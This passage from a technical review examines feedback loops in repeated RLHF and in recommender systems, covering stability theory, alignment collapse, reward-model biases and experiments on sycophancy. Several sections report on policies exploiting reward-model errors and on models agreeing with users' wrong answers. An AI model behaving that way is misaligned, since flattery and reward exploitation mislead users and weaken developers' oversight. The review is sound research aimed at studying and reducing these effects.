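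The ρ in the theorem is also the largest gain anywhere, but the gain in a real loop may vary with the model's state. In the earlier example with a moving reference policy, the gain fell from 1.65 to 0.61 as the trait spread. Such a loop doesn't meet the theorem's condition but still settles, because the share of responses with a trait can't exceed 100%. In practice, a high loop gain is more likely to push a habit to its maximum, or make it swing back and forth, than to make it grow without limit.

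Limited data weaken the guarantee further. Perdomo and colleagues prove only that a model trained on a finite number of samples per round comes close to the stable point and stays near it. Their proof requires ρ to be below one half, and the number of samples required rises exponentially with the number of dimensions in the data, so this result has little practical use for text.

### A stable model can still be badly biased

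The definition of stability does not refer to what the designers wanted. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, in which people hear nothing that contradicts their beliefs. To check for stability, developers collect data under the current model, retrain, and see whether the new model does any better on those data. A biased model passes this test if the labels have the same bias.

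In the earlier example of a 55:45 preference, with the original reference policy and τ = 0.04, the trait reaches 94% in the first round and stays there. The loop gain is zero, which is as stable as a loop can be by the standards of performative prediction. A low loop gain means that repetition adds little to the first round's shift, but that shift may already be large.

Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models lie close together when the loss is strongly convex and the data change little when the model changes. The distance between them is at most 2Kε/μ, where K is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. But "optimal" here means having the lowest prediction loss on the data that follow deployment. If labellers consistently prefer flattery, a reward model that predicts this preference accurately can be both stable and optimal.

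### Applying the theorem to iterated RLHF

Wolf and colleagues apply the theory to repeated rounds of RLHF by treating the reward model as the model that developers retrain. Its distribution map includes all of policy training. Developers optimise a policy against the reward model, sample responses from that policy, and collect labels on them. A reward model is stable if fitting it to the new comparisons gives the same reward model. It would then still be accurate on the responses of a policy optimised against it, and overoptimisation in the sense of Gao and colleagues would have disappeared.

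They conclude, however, that the sensitivity condition generally fails. A small change in the reward model can greatly change the policy that PPO finds, and so also the responses in the next batch. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee convergence at a steady rate. This removes a guarantee, and is not evidence that the process diverges. (Their experiments, which concern training schedules, found that overoptimisation tended to decrease over the rounds.)

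*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves that when a policy maximises reward with no penalty, the best achievable reward changes smoothly as the reward function changes. But the policy that achieves it can change abruptly, because several actions may be tied for best. If a policy chooses among m tied actions with equal probability, an arbitrarily small bonus for one of them makes it the only best choice and moves a fraction (m − 1)/m of the probability to it. That fraction is half with two tied actions and 90% with ten.

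Ties and near-ties are common in language because a question usually has many good answers, and a slight reward bias can determine which one is favoured. Xu notes that developers use this effect deliberately, for example when they add a small length penalty to a reward for correct answers to shorten reasoning. In the example Xu discusses, a correct answer receives a reward of 1 and the penalty is 0.0003 for each token of deviation from a target length, so a deviation of 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3.

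Xu trained a 72-billion-parameter model using three reward models, one each for safety, human values and general tasks. Slightly changing the safety reward model led to large differences on safety and values benchmarks, as did removing about 200 ambiguous prompts from the training data. Xu compared three trained models, and some of the difference could be ordinary variation between runs, which Xu attributes to noise in the optimisation.

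Regularisation makes an exactly optimised policy respond smoothly to changes in the reward. The policy's sensitivity is proportional to 1/τ, where τ is the strength of the regularisation, so it can still be enormous when τ is small. Xu proves smoothness for a bonus that rewards randomness in the policy, and the same mathematics applies to the KL penalty. If no response's reward changes by more than Δ, the exactly optimised policy moves at most a fraction Δ/(2τ) of its probability. At τ = 0.4, changing rewards by up to 0.01 moves at most 1.25% of the probability. At τ = 0.0001, the value that Wolf and colleagues used, the formula gives 50. Since a policy can't move more than all of its probability, the formula sets no useful limit there.

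This suggests a rough formula for the loop gain of a single trait. With a fixed reference policy and the same simplified rewards as before, a small rise in the reward gap raises the trait's share p by p(1 − p)/τ times that amount. Let k be the effect in the other direction, meaning the change in the next fitted gap per unit of change in the share. Then

ρ = |k| · p(1 − p) / τ

If the labels fit the Bradley–Terry formula and preferences never change, k and the loop gain are both zero. If instead a rise of ten percentage points in the share raises the next gap by 0.02, perhaps because people get used to the trait, then k = 0.2. At p = 50%, the loop gain is then 0.125 for τ = 0.4 but 1.25 for τ = 0.04, so the same mild effect on people's tastes fades out under weak optimisation and grows under strong optimisation. Nobody can determine k from a reward model, because measuring it would require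 labels on comparable responses from people who had used different versions of the policy.

### When the environment has a memory

The basic theory also leaves out the time tastes take to change. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, mention several extensions with memory. In one, by Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, the new data depend on both the current model and the previous state of the population. If that dependence is weak enough, retraining still converges to a matching model and population.

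*Performative reinforcement learning* applies these ideas to agents that act in an environment. Perdomo and colleagues point out that a policy always influences its own data, because its actions determine which situations it encounters. Repeated risk minimisation then means collecting a batch of experience under one policy, finding the best policy for that batch, and starting again. Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues studied the harder case in which the environment gradually shifts in response to the policy. For a chatbot, the environment would include users who slowly adapt to it, and a one-round test could miss most of that change.

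### Training on earlier data as well

Keeping old datasets can make retraining more stable. Khorsandi and colleagues proved that training on an equal mixture of the two latest datasets raises the limit on the loop gain from 1 to 2/√3, about 1.155. The result uses a different measure of sensitivity from the original theorem's and requires strong convexity in the model's predictions instead of its parameters, a more plausible assumption for neural networks. Averages over more datasets also converge in their analysis, but their best guarantee is for two. Under the original theorem's assumptions, they also found that for some problems no mixture of past datasets shrinks the remaining distance by more than a factor of 2/ρ per round.

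In a credit-scoring simulation, using two datasets instead of one cut the disturbance from each deployment almost in half in the early rounds. Adding more datasets continued to help, but by less each time.

In a one-number loop like those in the table, mixing datasets helps a great deal against overcorrection. With a feedback of −1.5, plain retraining swings ever more widely, while training on the average of the last two datasets settles. This works because successive positions fall on opposite sides of the stable point, so their average is close to it. With a feedback of +1.5, the model moves ever further from the stable point under either method, because the positions are on the same side and averaging them only delays the movement.

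Khorsandi and colleagues also prove that mixing leaves the stable points unchanged. Old data can therefore slow the growth of a self-reinforcing bias without reducing its final size. In the loop with ρ = 0.9 and a first step of 0.1, the drift after ten rounds is 0.65 if each round uses only the newest data. It is 0.26 if developers pool the data from all rounds equally, but it would still eventually approach 1.0. Someone who stopped measuring after ten rounds might conclude that the loop had nearly settled.

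### Alignment collapse

Ordinary iterated RLHF trains each policy as if the reward model would never change. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that ignoring these changes can cause a bias to grow. They describe the process as a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy is the leader and the next reward model is the follower, because developers fit the reward model to data made from the policy's responses.

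Write θ for the policy's parameters now, and φ for the reward model's. The policy's objective J(θ, φ) is the usual average reward minus the KL penalty. If φ*(θ) is the reward model that results from training on the policy's responses, then the full effect of a small change in the policy is

dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) · (dφ*/dθ)

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. Gauthier and colleagues call the second the *parameter-steering* term. It measures how a change in the policy alters the policy's reward by changing the next reward model. PPO and similar methods leave this term out.

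They then show that following the full gradient is equivalent to ordinary training with a different reward. Each response earns its normal score plus a correction, which is the amount by which training the reward model on that response would raise the policy's average reward. The correction is expensive to compute, since it requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter of the reward model. A cheaper version considers only how training on a response would change that response's own score. For a reward model that learns from numerical ratings by squared error, this correction is

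−(r − U) · ‖∇r‖²

where r is the response's current score, U is its true value according to the labels, and ‖∇r‖² measures how strongly the score reacts to training. If the reward model overrates a response, new labels will pull its score down, so the correction is negative. For an underrated response it is positive. A policy trained on the corrected reward gains less from errors that the next labels would expose.

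Gauthier and colleagues argue that without the correction, the policy moves towards responses that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those responses can reinforce the errors. They call this *alignment collapse*. It can happen even when the overrated responses are labelled accurately, partly because a reward model that is too simple to be right everywhere will fit the kinds of responses it is trained on and be wrong about others. As the policy changes, so do those training responses, and the reward model may lose whatever accuracy it had about the better responses that the policy no longer produces.

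The correction covers only one source of bias. If labellers themselves favour a trait, U includes their preference, so r − U is zero for a reward model that has learned it and the correction does nothing. Another problem is that the exact version favours any response that would raise the next reward model's scores on average. Training a simple reward model on one response may wrongly raise its scores for others, so the exact version could reward a policy for responses that make the reward model less accurate. The version that needs less compute avoids this because it ignores effects on other responses.

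### Testing foresighted policy optimisation

Gauthier and colleagues call training with the correction *foresighted policy optimisation*. They first tested it in a simulation where a point in ten-dimensional space stood in for a response, and its true value fell off around a single peak. The reward model was a small neural network with two layers of 32 units. In each of 4,000 iterations, the policy took 15 steps towards higher reward, and the reward model then trained on the 50 most recent samples, five of them new. The policy converged to the peak with the correction, whereas under ordinary iterated RLHF it approached the peak and then drifted away.

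Collapse was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true values, and ordinary iterated RLHF worked substantially better with a larger one. Developers may therefore be able to avoid much of the problem with a better reward model and no foresight. The correction also had an advantage in the comparison, because it used the true value of each response during policy training and ordinary RLHF did not. Part of the improvement may come from this extra information.

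The second test used a language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. In each of 500 iterations, the policy produced eight responses to a prompt, the program selected the one with the highest score, and the policy trained on it. The reward model was a small pretrained network in which only the final scoring layers could change. A frozen copy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model stood in for human labellers. The experiment compared three ways of scoring the responses: the plain reward, the reward with a correction computed from the frozen model's true preferences, and the reward with a correction estimated without access to those preferences. The estimate is based on how the reward model has recently changed. If its latest update lowered a response's score relative to an alternative's, the reward model had probably been overrating that response.

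Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the final policies' answers to the 817 prompts of TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. The answers had no labels showing which policy produced them.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction with true preferences, against ordinary RLHF | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Estimated correction, against ordinary RLHF | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
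| Correction with true preferences, against estimated correction | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The first row has the same weakness as the simulation, because the selection step had access to the preferences that the reward model was meant to learn. Real developers would have to pay for those labels, and could use them to improve the reward model directly. The estimated correction is a fairer test of foresight, but its advantage is small. Almost half of the comparisons were ties, and the difference is significant at the 5% level only in a one-sided test (p = 0.029; a two-sided test gives about 0.057). The test also treats the two policies as fixed, so it doesn't account for variation between training runs.

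The main limits Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge are that their derivation requires the reward model's loss to be strongly convex, which is not true of large neural networks, and that their language model experiments are small. The preferences in those experiments also came from a model, whose choices may be more consistent than those of human labellers and do not change in response to the policy. The reward model was deliberately limited, which is the condition that favoured collapse in their own simulation. The results suggest that correcting for the policy's influence can improve training, but they compare only the final policies, so they do not show a particular bias growing from one round to the next in a language model.

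## Feedback loops in recommender systems

Recommender systems choose which videos, products or posts a website shows each visitor. Developers regularly retrain them on visitors' responses, a cycle much like iterated RLHF. Researchers have studied how many such cycles affect a small initial preference, mostly in simulations but also on live platforms.

### How the loop works

*Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) divides the feedback loop into three stages. The platform records what people click, watch or buy; developers train a model on those records; and the model selects what people see next. People can click only on what the platform shows them, so the next model learns little about items they weren't shown.

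Castells and Jannach (2023) point out in *Recommender Systems* that records such as clicks usually contain only positive entries. If there is no record of someone watching a film, they may dislike it or may never have come across it. *Exposure bias* arises when a model treats lack of exposure as lack of interest. It contributes to *popularity bias*, the tendency to recommend a few popular items very often and ignore most of the others.

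Suppose two songs are equally good, and one in ten people who see either song clicks on it. If the platform shows song A to 60 of every 100 visitors and song B to the other 40, A gets six clicks and B gets four. A system that ranks songs by total clicks then puts A first for everyone, and B may never be shown again.

The loop in this example affects only the data, and people's tastes stay the same. A loop can also change people's tastes, if seeing a lot of something changes how much they like it. More representative data can correct a distorted record of people's tastes, but if the tastes have changed, it will only record the new ones more accurately.

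### Growth through the data alone

A simulation can hold users' tastes fixed to isolate the feedback loop that runs through the data. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users. At each step, ten new items arrived and each user chose one item. The users knew their own tastes almost perfectly but gave some extra weight to items near the top of the recommendation list. The paper compared four common recommendation methods with random recommendations and with ideal ones based on the users' true tastes.

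Chaney and colleagues measured how alike people's behaviour became by pairing each user with the most similar other user. They counted the items both had chosen as a share of all the items either had chosen. When they trained each system once, halfway through 100 steps, paired users briefly became slightly more alike than under ideal recommendations. When they retrained at every step after the first ten, the excess similarity kept growing, but users did not like their choices any better. Users who benefited least from the recommendations tended to be the most homogenised.

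The single training used 50 steps of behaviour from before any personal recommendations, whereas the retrained systems started with only ten, so a poorer start could explain part of the difference. *Human Interaction with Recommendation Systems* (2017) offers some support for a feedback effect from another simulation. It used *matrix factorisation*, which describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers and predicts interest from how well the two lists match. Performance suffered much more when the training data came from an earlier model's recommendations than when they came from random selections.

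*Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) started from about a million real ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 members of the website MovieLens. In each of 20 rounds, a recommender gave every member a list of films, and a program simulated their choices and added them to the data for the next round. With all three algorithms tested, the average popularity of the recommended films rose over the rounds. The recommendations also covered less and less of the catalogue.

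Women had supplied only a quarter of the ratings, and their recorded tastes moved further from their starting point than men's did, towards the initial tastes of the whole, mostly male, population. The paper stresses that this is a change in the system's record of people, whose real tastes may not have changed. The simulated members chose films only by their position in the list, so they could not turn down a film because it didn't suit them.

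Mansoury and colleagues also derive how quickly the data shift. If recommended films are more popular than the films in the existing data by an average of θ, then adding K new choices to D existing ones raises the average popularity in the data by

Kθ / (D + K)

A batch that makes up 1% of the combined data therefore closes 1% of the gap. This is one reason keeping old data slows a loop. But the derivation assumes that a system always recommends films more popular than the ones it learned from, and some systems may not.

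*Crank up the volume* (2019) found large differences between algorithms in a single round. In its data, users preferred action films to romances by 67.5% to 32.5%. Algorithms that copy the choices of similar users exaggerated this preference. Two matrix-factorisation methods reduced it, and a third left it almost unchanged. A method that weakens a preference each time it retrains is unlikely to cause runaway growth.

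### Growth through changed tastes

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, give a simple model of the loop through people. Write μ_t for a person's interest in an item, or in a category of items, after t exposures to it. A positive μ makes a click likely and a negative one makes it unlikely. If the change in interest at each exposure depends linearly on its current level, then

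μ_(t+1) = (1 + k) · μ_t + b

Here k measures how strongly existing interest reinforces itself, and b is a constant drift. For any k other than zero, the solution is

μ_t = μ* + (1 + k)^t · (μ_0 − μ*), with μ* = −b/k

At the level μ*, further exposure changes nothing. Each exposure multiplies the distance from μ* by 1 + k, whose absolute value is the loop gain, so there are three main cases:

- If k is above 0, the distance grows exponentially and interest runs away in whichever direction it started.
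- If k is between −2 and 0, the distance shrinks and interest settles at μ*.
- If k is below −2, interest swings from one side of μ* to the other by a growing amount.

With k = 0.1 and b = 0, for instance, an interest of 0.1 grows to 0.26 after ten exposures and 4.5 after forty. In their simulations, Jiang and colleagues convert interest into a click probability with σ, the same function used in the Bradley–Terry formula. A person whose interest starts at 0.1 clicks 52.5% of the time at first, 56% after ten exposures, 66% after twenty, 85% after thirty and 99% after forty. Someone who starts at −0.1 clicks about 1% of the time after forty exposures.

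In this model, the recommender doesn't affect k, only how often the person sees the item and therefore how quickly their interest changes.

Jiang and colleagues call unlimited movement away from the starting point *degeneracy*, and they prove that it also occurs when interest changes partly at random. In the strong form, interest goes to an extreme and stays there. Their theorem for this form requires an average outward push that doesn't fade as interest becomes more extreme. The weak form requires only some chance of a rise when interest is high and some chance of a fall when it is low. Even an interest that tends to return to normal can meet this condition if random shocks can be arbitrarily large, because the shocks will eventually carry it past any given level. Weak degeneracy is therefore poor evidence of a self-reinforcing loop.

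In the main simulation, a system showed a user five items at a time from a pool of 100, for 5,000 steps. Systems that tried to maximise clicks soon settled on the same five items. A system with perfect knowledge of the user's interests pushed those interests to extremes faster than two standard algorithms that learn by trial and error. Random recommendations slowed this drift the most but did not prevent it.

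In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) object that this model treats items as unrelated and assumes that the system never stops showing any of them. They model a matrix-factorisation recommender that gives each item a score s for a particular user and shows it with probability proportional to exp(βs). The user's reactions are always slightly more extreme than the system predicts, with slightly more likes for items with positive scores and slightly fewer for those with negative scores. The system adjusts its scores to match, and the user's taste then moves a little further.

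Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, if the items are varied enough, the user's recorded preferences stop changing only at complete indifference, and that this state is unstable. From any other starting point, the overall strength of the preferences increases at every step, which they call *preference amplification*. The result depends heavily on the assumption that the user always responds slightly more strongly than predicted, because without it the expected adjustment would be zero. The proof also doesn't establish how fast or how far the preferences grow.

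In the simulations, recommendations narrowed faster when β was higher, and more impressionable users drifted further. Content that made up only 0.1% of the catalogue took a growing share of recommendations for users who were initially drawn to it. Smaller adjustments after each reaction slowed the narrowing.

Changes in taste are a side effect in both these models. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argue that long-term optimisation can also give a system a direct incentive to change people's tastes, because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. The same concern would apply to a language model policy whose training took account of its effect on future labellers.

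### Evidence from real platforms

*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) tries to explain a contradiction in research on YouTube. In some studies, automated accounts that blindly followed recommendations reached increasingly extreme videos. But records of real users' browsing showed that people mostly reached extreme videos in other ways, such as through links on other websites. People who watched such videos also didn't watch more of them late in long sessions driven by recommendations.

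Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that real users ignore recommendations that don't interest them. They simulated 600 users and 600 items on five political topics, from far left to far right. When users started with one far-right video and then picked recommendations at random, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% in 20 steps. With the same algorithm, users who followed their own tastes consumed less extreme material on average than if they had chosen from the whole catalogue without a recommender. The simulation used only one set of parameters and kept users' tastes fixed.

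The results of earlier field studies also conflict, as Jiang and colleagues note in their literature review. Nguyen and colleagues found that MovieLens recommended a narrower range of films over time, and that its members watched a narrower range too. Bakshy, Messing and Adamic found that on Facebook, people's own choices did more to create echo chambers than the algorithm did.

Kalimeris and colleagues tested an intervention on Facebook's video recommender. They selected users for whom borderline nudity had made up more than 25% of the videos they saw over a week. For half of these users, they multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1. The test ran for three weeks with 37,000 users in each group. Compared with the control group, the treated users saw less and less of this material, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

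So a system that learned from engagement had been showing these people more of the material than was good for engagement. It is less clear whether a feedback loop caused this, because cutting the scores would reduce exposure with or without a loop, and the experiment did not measure people's tastes.

The contrast between selective and indiscriminate users also matters for simulations of preference training. Human labellers may like a little flattery but reject a lot of it, for example, so a simulation will probably exaggerate a trait's growth if its labellers' preference for the trait stays the same however extreme the trait becomes.

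### Remedies and their counterparts in preference training

Researchers have never tested most remedies for recommender bias in a running feedback loop. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, cite a survey of work on popularity bias in which 115 of 127 studies used only fixed data, with no updates to the model. They screened 347 papers for remedies that researchers had tested while the model kept retraining, and found 24. Fourteen of these used only simulations, seven used only live tests that compared two groups of real users, and three used both.

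Even the live tests provide little evidence about whether a bias kept growing. Six of the seven live-only studies measured performance, such as how often people clicked, but not fairness. Stoecker and colleagues also mention evidence that some remedies work at first but fail in the long run.

One common remedy is *random exploration*, in which the system sometimes shows items that it would not normally choose. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) illustrates the effect of exploration with a model of political opinions. Each opinion is a number between 0 and 1, and each recommendation moves it a fraction of the way towards the recommended content. If the system always shows content at 1 to everyone above 0.5 and content at 0 to everyone else, people who start at 0.51 and 0.49 drift to opposite extremes.

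Now suppose the system picks content at random a fraction ε of the time. The average recommendation becomes 1 − ε/2 for people above the midpoint and ε/2 for people below it. With ε = 0.2, opinions hover around 0.9 and 0.1, unless chance moves someone across the midpoint. This exploration makes the extremes milder and reduces engagement somewhat, but the two groups remain far apart.

Exploration can even make the problem worse. When Jiang and colleagues added a little noise to the scores of their perfectly informed system, the user's interests became extreme faster, because the noise helped the system find items whose appeal grew more quickly. More noise slowed the process again.

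In preference training, exploration means asking labellers to compare responses that the current policy rarely produces, such as those from the original model. When 99% of a policy's responses have a trait, only about two of every hundred pairs contain one response with the trait and one without, and only these mixed pairs can change the reward gap for that trait. Replacing ten of every hundred pairs with mixed ones raises the number to about 12. Like other new labels, labels on these pairs can correct a reward model's mistakes but not a preference that the labellers share.

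*Exposure reweighting* corrects the data instead of changing the recommendations. It divides each click by the probability that the person would see the item. In the two-song example, A's six clicks become 6/0.6 = 10 and B's four become 4/0.4 = 10, so the false difference disappears. The method can't help with items that the system never shows, and is unreliable for items it shows very rarely. In a preliminary test with repeated training, Chaney and colleagues found that reweighting made users' behaviour less uniform and their choices better. Stoecker and colleagues list five studies of forms of reweighting in a running feedback loop, and two of the studies included live tests.

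Developers of language models could weight each response by π_ref(y | x)/π(y | x) to make the weighted data resemble samples from the reference policy. They can calculate both probabilities exactly, but the ratio varies widely for long texts. If the two policies' probabilities differ by 5% in the same direction on each of 200 tokens, the ratio for the whole response is about 17,000. Weighting by how common a trait is would be more practical. It would matter most when the Bradley–Terry formula fits poorly and the choice of pairs affects the fitted scores.

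Jiang and colleagues also recommend continually adding items to the pool of candidates. A system that shows a fixed number of items per step will eventually show some of them an unlimited number of times, unless the pool grows at least in proportion to time. In their simulation, growth in proportion to the square root of time was enough to stop the drift under random recommendations, and nearly enough under an algorithm that always tries new items first. Another learning algorithm needed growth in proportion to time, and the perfectly informed system kept drifting at every growth rate they tested.

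The new responses a language model constantly produces offer little protection on their own. An "item" in Jiang and colleagues' model can be a whole category, and a thousand new flattering answers still belong to the same category. The equivalent of a growing pool of items would be new kinds of responses, perhaps from other models or human writers.

De Pasquale and colleagues argue that a single correction may not last, because the feedback loop can bring the bias back. They treat recommendation as a control problem, in which the system repeatedly measures an outcome and adjusts. In one method, the system sets a target for how much exposure each group of items should receive over time, then raises the scores of any group that has fallen behind, in proportion to the shortfall. The equivalent in preference training would be measuring how common a trait is after every round and adjusting the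 penalty on it, instead of calculating the penalty once.

### How far the analogy holds

The data loop is weaker in preference training, because labellers see both responses in a pair and reject one. If labellers don't care about a trait, they choose the response with the trait in half of the pairs where only one response has it. This holds whether the policy shows the trait in 10% or 90% of responses, so the reward gap stays at zero apart from sampling error. But click counts rise with exposure even if people are indifferent, so the results of Chaney and Mansoury don't carry over directly to a reward model fitted to comparisons.

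Recommender feedback loops are more relevant when developers train models on reactions to single responses, such as the thumbs-up clicks that OpenAI used for ChatGPT. If 90% of answers contain a list and users are equally likely to like any answer, then about 90% of the liked answers will contain a list. A model that learns to imitate the liked answers will keep using lists, although this alone would not make lists more common.

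The reference policy is another difference. Kalimeris and colleagues' rule, with probabilities proportional to exp(βs), is the exact solution for RLHF with β = 1/τ and a reference policy that gives every item the same probability. Their recommender can therefore concentrate on any part of the catalogue as its scores grow. In RLHF, keeping the original reference policy prevents this build-up as long as the reward gap stays the same, but it doesn't prevent changing tastes from increasing the gap.

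In the model of Kalimeris and colleagues, preferences grow because the same person receives the recommendations, changes a little and then supplies the next feedback. Paid labellers are usually not the people whose tastes a chatbot might change, so users could get used to flattery without affecting the next reward model. The loop returns when developers train on users' own ratings. It might also form, more slowly, if the same labellers read one model's responses for months.

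Many recommenders adapt to each person, so their users' tastes can drift in opposite directions. A language model trained on everyone's labels has a single policy, and opposite changes in taste would partly cancel out in its reward model. A change that most people share would affect the answers everyone receives, including people who never wanted the change.

The studies of recommenders may also understate how strong a trait can become in a language model. A recommender can only choose among existing items, whereas a language model writes its own answers. After a few rounds of training, labellers could be comparing responses that are all more flattering than anything in the first batch.

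## Experiments that measure a reward bias and then optimise against it

Researchers can measure a reward model's bias by scoring any response they choose. They can then optimise a policy against the same reward model and check whether its behaviour changes in the predicted direction. Nearly all experiments of this kind cover a single round of training, so they don't test whether the effect grows over repeated rounds.

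### Biases in current reward models

Fein and colleagues measured several biases in four reward models that ranked near the top of a public leaderboard, and in an older one based on DeBERTa, a small language model. To test for length bias on school mathematics problems, they had each reward model score a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer that ran to 477 words. If length made no difference, the padded and unpadded correct answers would beat the wrong one equally often.

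To test for overconfidence, the researchers began correct answers with a hedge ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think...") and checked how often the reward model still scored these above a wrong answer. To test for sycophancy, they took questions that the reward model normally got right and added a wrong suggestion from the user.

| Reward model | Correct answer wins, normal length | Correct answer wins, padded | Accuracy lost when the correct answer hedges | User's wrong answer wins |
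|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 23.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 30.8% |

The older model has the usual bias towards long answers. It was no better than chance on answers of normal length, but it picked the correct answer 84% of the time when that answer was padded. The four newer models have the opposite bias on this test, which Fein and colleagues connect to training data that the developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers. On a general benchmark, the same four models still tended to score longer responses higher (rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.47), possibly because the longer responses there were better. So the direction of a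 length bias can depend on the responses used to measure it.

All five models gave hedged answers lower scores. This is reasonable when the answer is correct, but a wrong answer should score higher with a hedge than without one. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, the four newer models preferred the hedged wrong answer to the unhedged one less than 6% of the time.

The remaining biases were less uniform. The order of the options affected every reward model's accuracy, but by very different amounts. Scores also correlated weakly, at about 0.1 on average, with how typical a text was of a particular language model's writing. However, all five reward models favoured text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37.

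Fein and colleagues then tried a simple correction. A reward model represents each response as a long list of numbers, h, just before it computes the score. They averaged h over responses with a trait, subtracted the average over responses without it, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that stands for the trait. The correction removes that direction from every response before scoring:

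h_corrected = h − (p · h) p

It nearly eliminated the penalty for hedging, which fell below 2 points in every model. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, padding lowered accuracy by about 6 points instead of 25. The older model lost its advantage on padded answers, and its accuracy fell to about 46% in both versions, so that advantage had come from the answers' length. Position bias shrank in some models and hardly changed in others. Removing the length, position and hedging directions together lowered average accuracy on the general benchmark by less than one point.

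The same method failed for sycophancy. On one set of tasks, it cut Skywork-Qwen-8B's agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions that the reward model would otherwise have got wrong, it also cut agreement with correct suggestions from 57.0% to 16.8%. The reward model seems to use much the same internal signal for both kinds of agreement, so the correction reduces both.

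### Does a measured bias change behaviour?

Fein and colleagues did not train any policies, so their results don't show whether a language model would pick up these biases. Lamparth and colleagues trained a language model against Skywork-Llama-8B, a reward model that loses 27 points of accuracy when the correct answer hedges. After 600 steps at τ = 0.02, the policy's stated confidence, averaged over four runs, was still at its starting level, although the bias might be expected to raise it. Stated confidence is not quite the same as a hedging phrase, but the experiment is a good reason not to predict a policy's habits from an audit of the reward model alone.

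At the strongest setting of the length penalty mentioned earlier, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. A likely explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedges, which add length, while the reward model already scores confident answers higher. A reward bias can therefore have little effect until a change to another part of the reward amplifies it. Lamparth and colleagues warn that developers who correct one bias per round could create another that carries over into the next round.

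They also prove that no statistic computed on a fixed set of test responses can distinguish a correction that works from one that moves the problem to another trait, even if the auditor knows the true reward of every response. Their proof changes only the reference policy, keeping the reward model, the correction and the test responses the same, and the outcome still ranges from success to harm. They recommend running best-of-N or a short training run and measuring several traits in the resulting responses. They reviewed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported information to show that it had removed a bias cleanly.

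Shapira and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on sycophancy, using factual questions from benchmarks such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA. In some prompts the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, and in others the user disputed the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored all 128 with public reward models.

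The agreeing responses had a higher average score than the corrections on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. This share was similar across reward models and benchmarks, and slightly higher when the user disputed an answer. The reward models had no general preference for agreement on these questions, since they favoured the correction on most prompts.

The researchers next divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to ordinary responses from a different model. As N increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others, as the mean-gap condition predicts. This result is partly expected, because the researchers used reward scores both to sort the prompts and to select the responses. The less obvious finding is that a gap measured on responses written to instructions also predicted the direction of change for responses that another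 model wrote without such instructions.

The model was also more sycophantic over the whole set of prompts after PPO training than before it. This is surprising if corrections scored higher on most of the prompts. The earlier model may already have corrected the user on many of those, leaving PPO little room to increase corrections but plenty of room to increase agreement on the rest. Where agreement scored higher, the margin may also have been larger. The comparison involves only one pair of models, so it isn't conclusive.

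### Sycophancy before and after preference training

Two Anthropic papers did much to establish the idea that RLHF makes models sycophantic. In one of them, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) gave models a description of the user, including the user's views, and then asked a question about politics, philosophy or AI research. Larger models repeated the user's view more often. The amount of RLHF made much less difference than model size, and the largest models were highly sycophantic even without RLHF.

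Sharma and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in five leading assistants across four kinds of task. They also found that people and reward models sometimes preferred a persuasive sycophantic answer to a correct one. Preference training is therefore a plausible cause, but testing finished assistants can't show when they became sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues describe the evidence from this period as mostly observational. Some kinds of sycophancy increased after RLHF, but it was often unclear whether the reward, the training algorithm or both caused the increase.

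Later studies have found conflicting effects even for model size. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which sycophancy increased with both model size and instruction tuning (training on examples of how to follow instructions), and a comparison of 17 models in which alignment training increased sycophancy but greater size helped models resist it.

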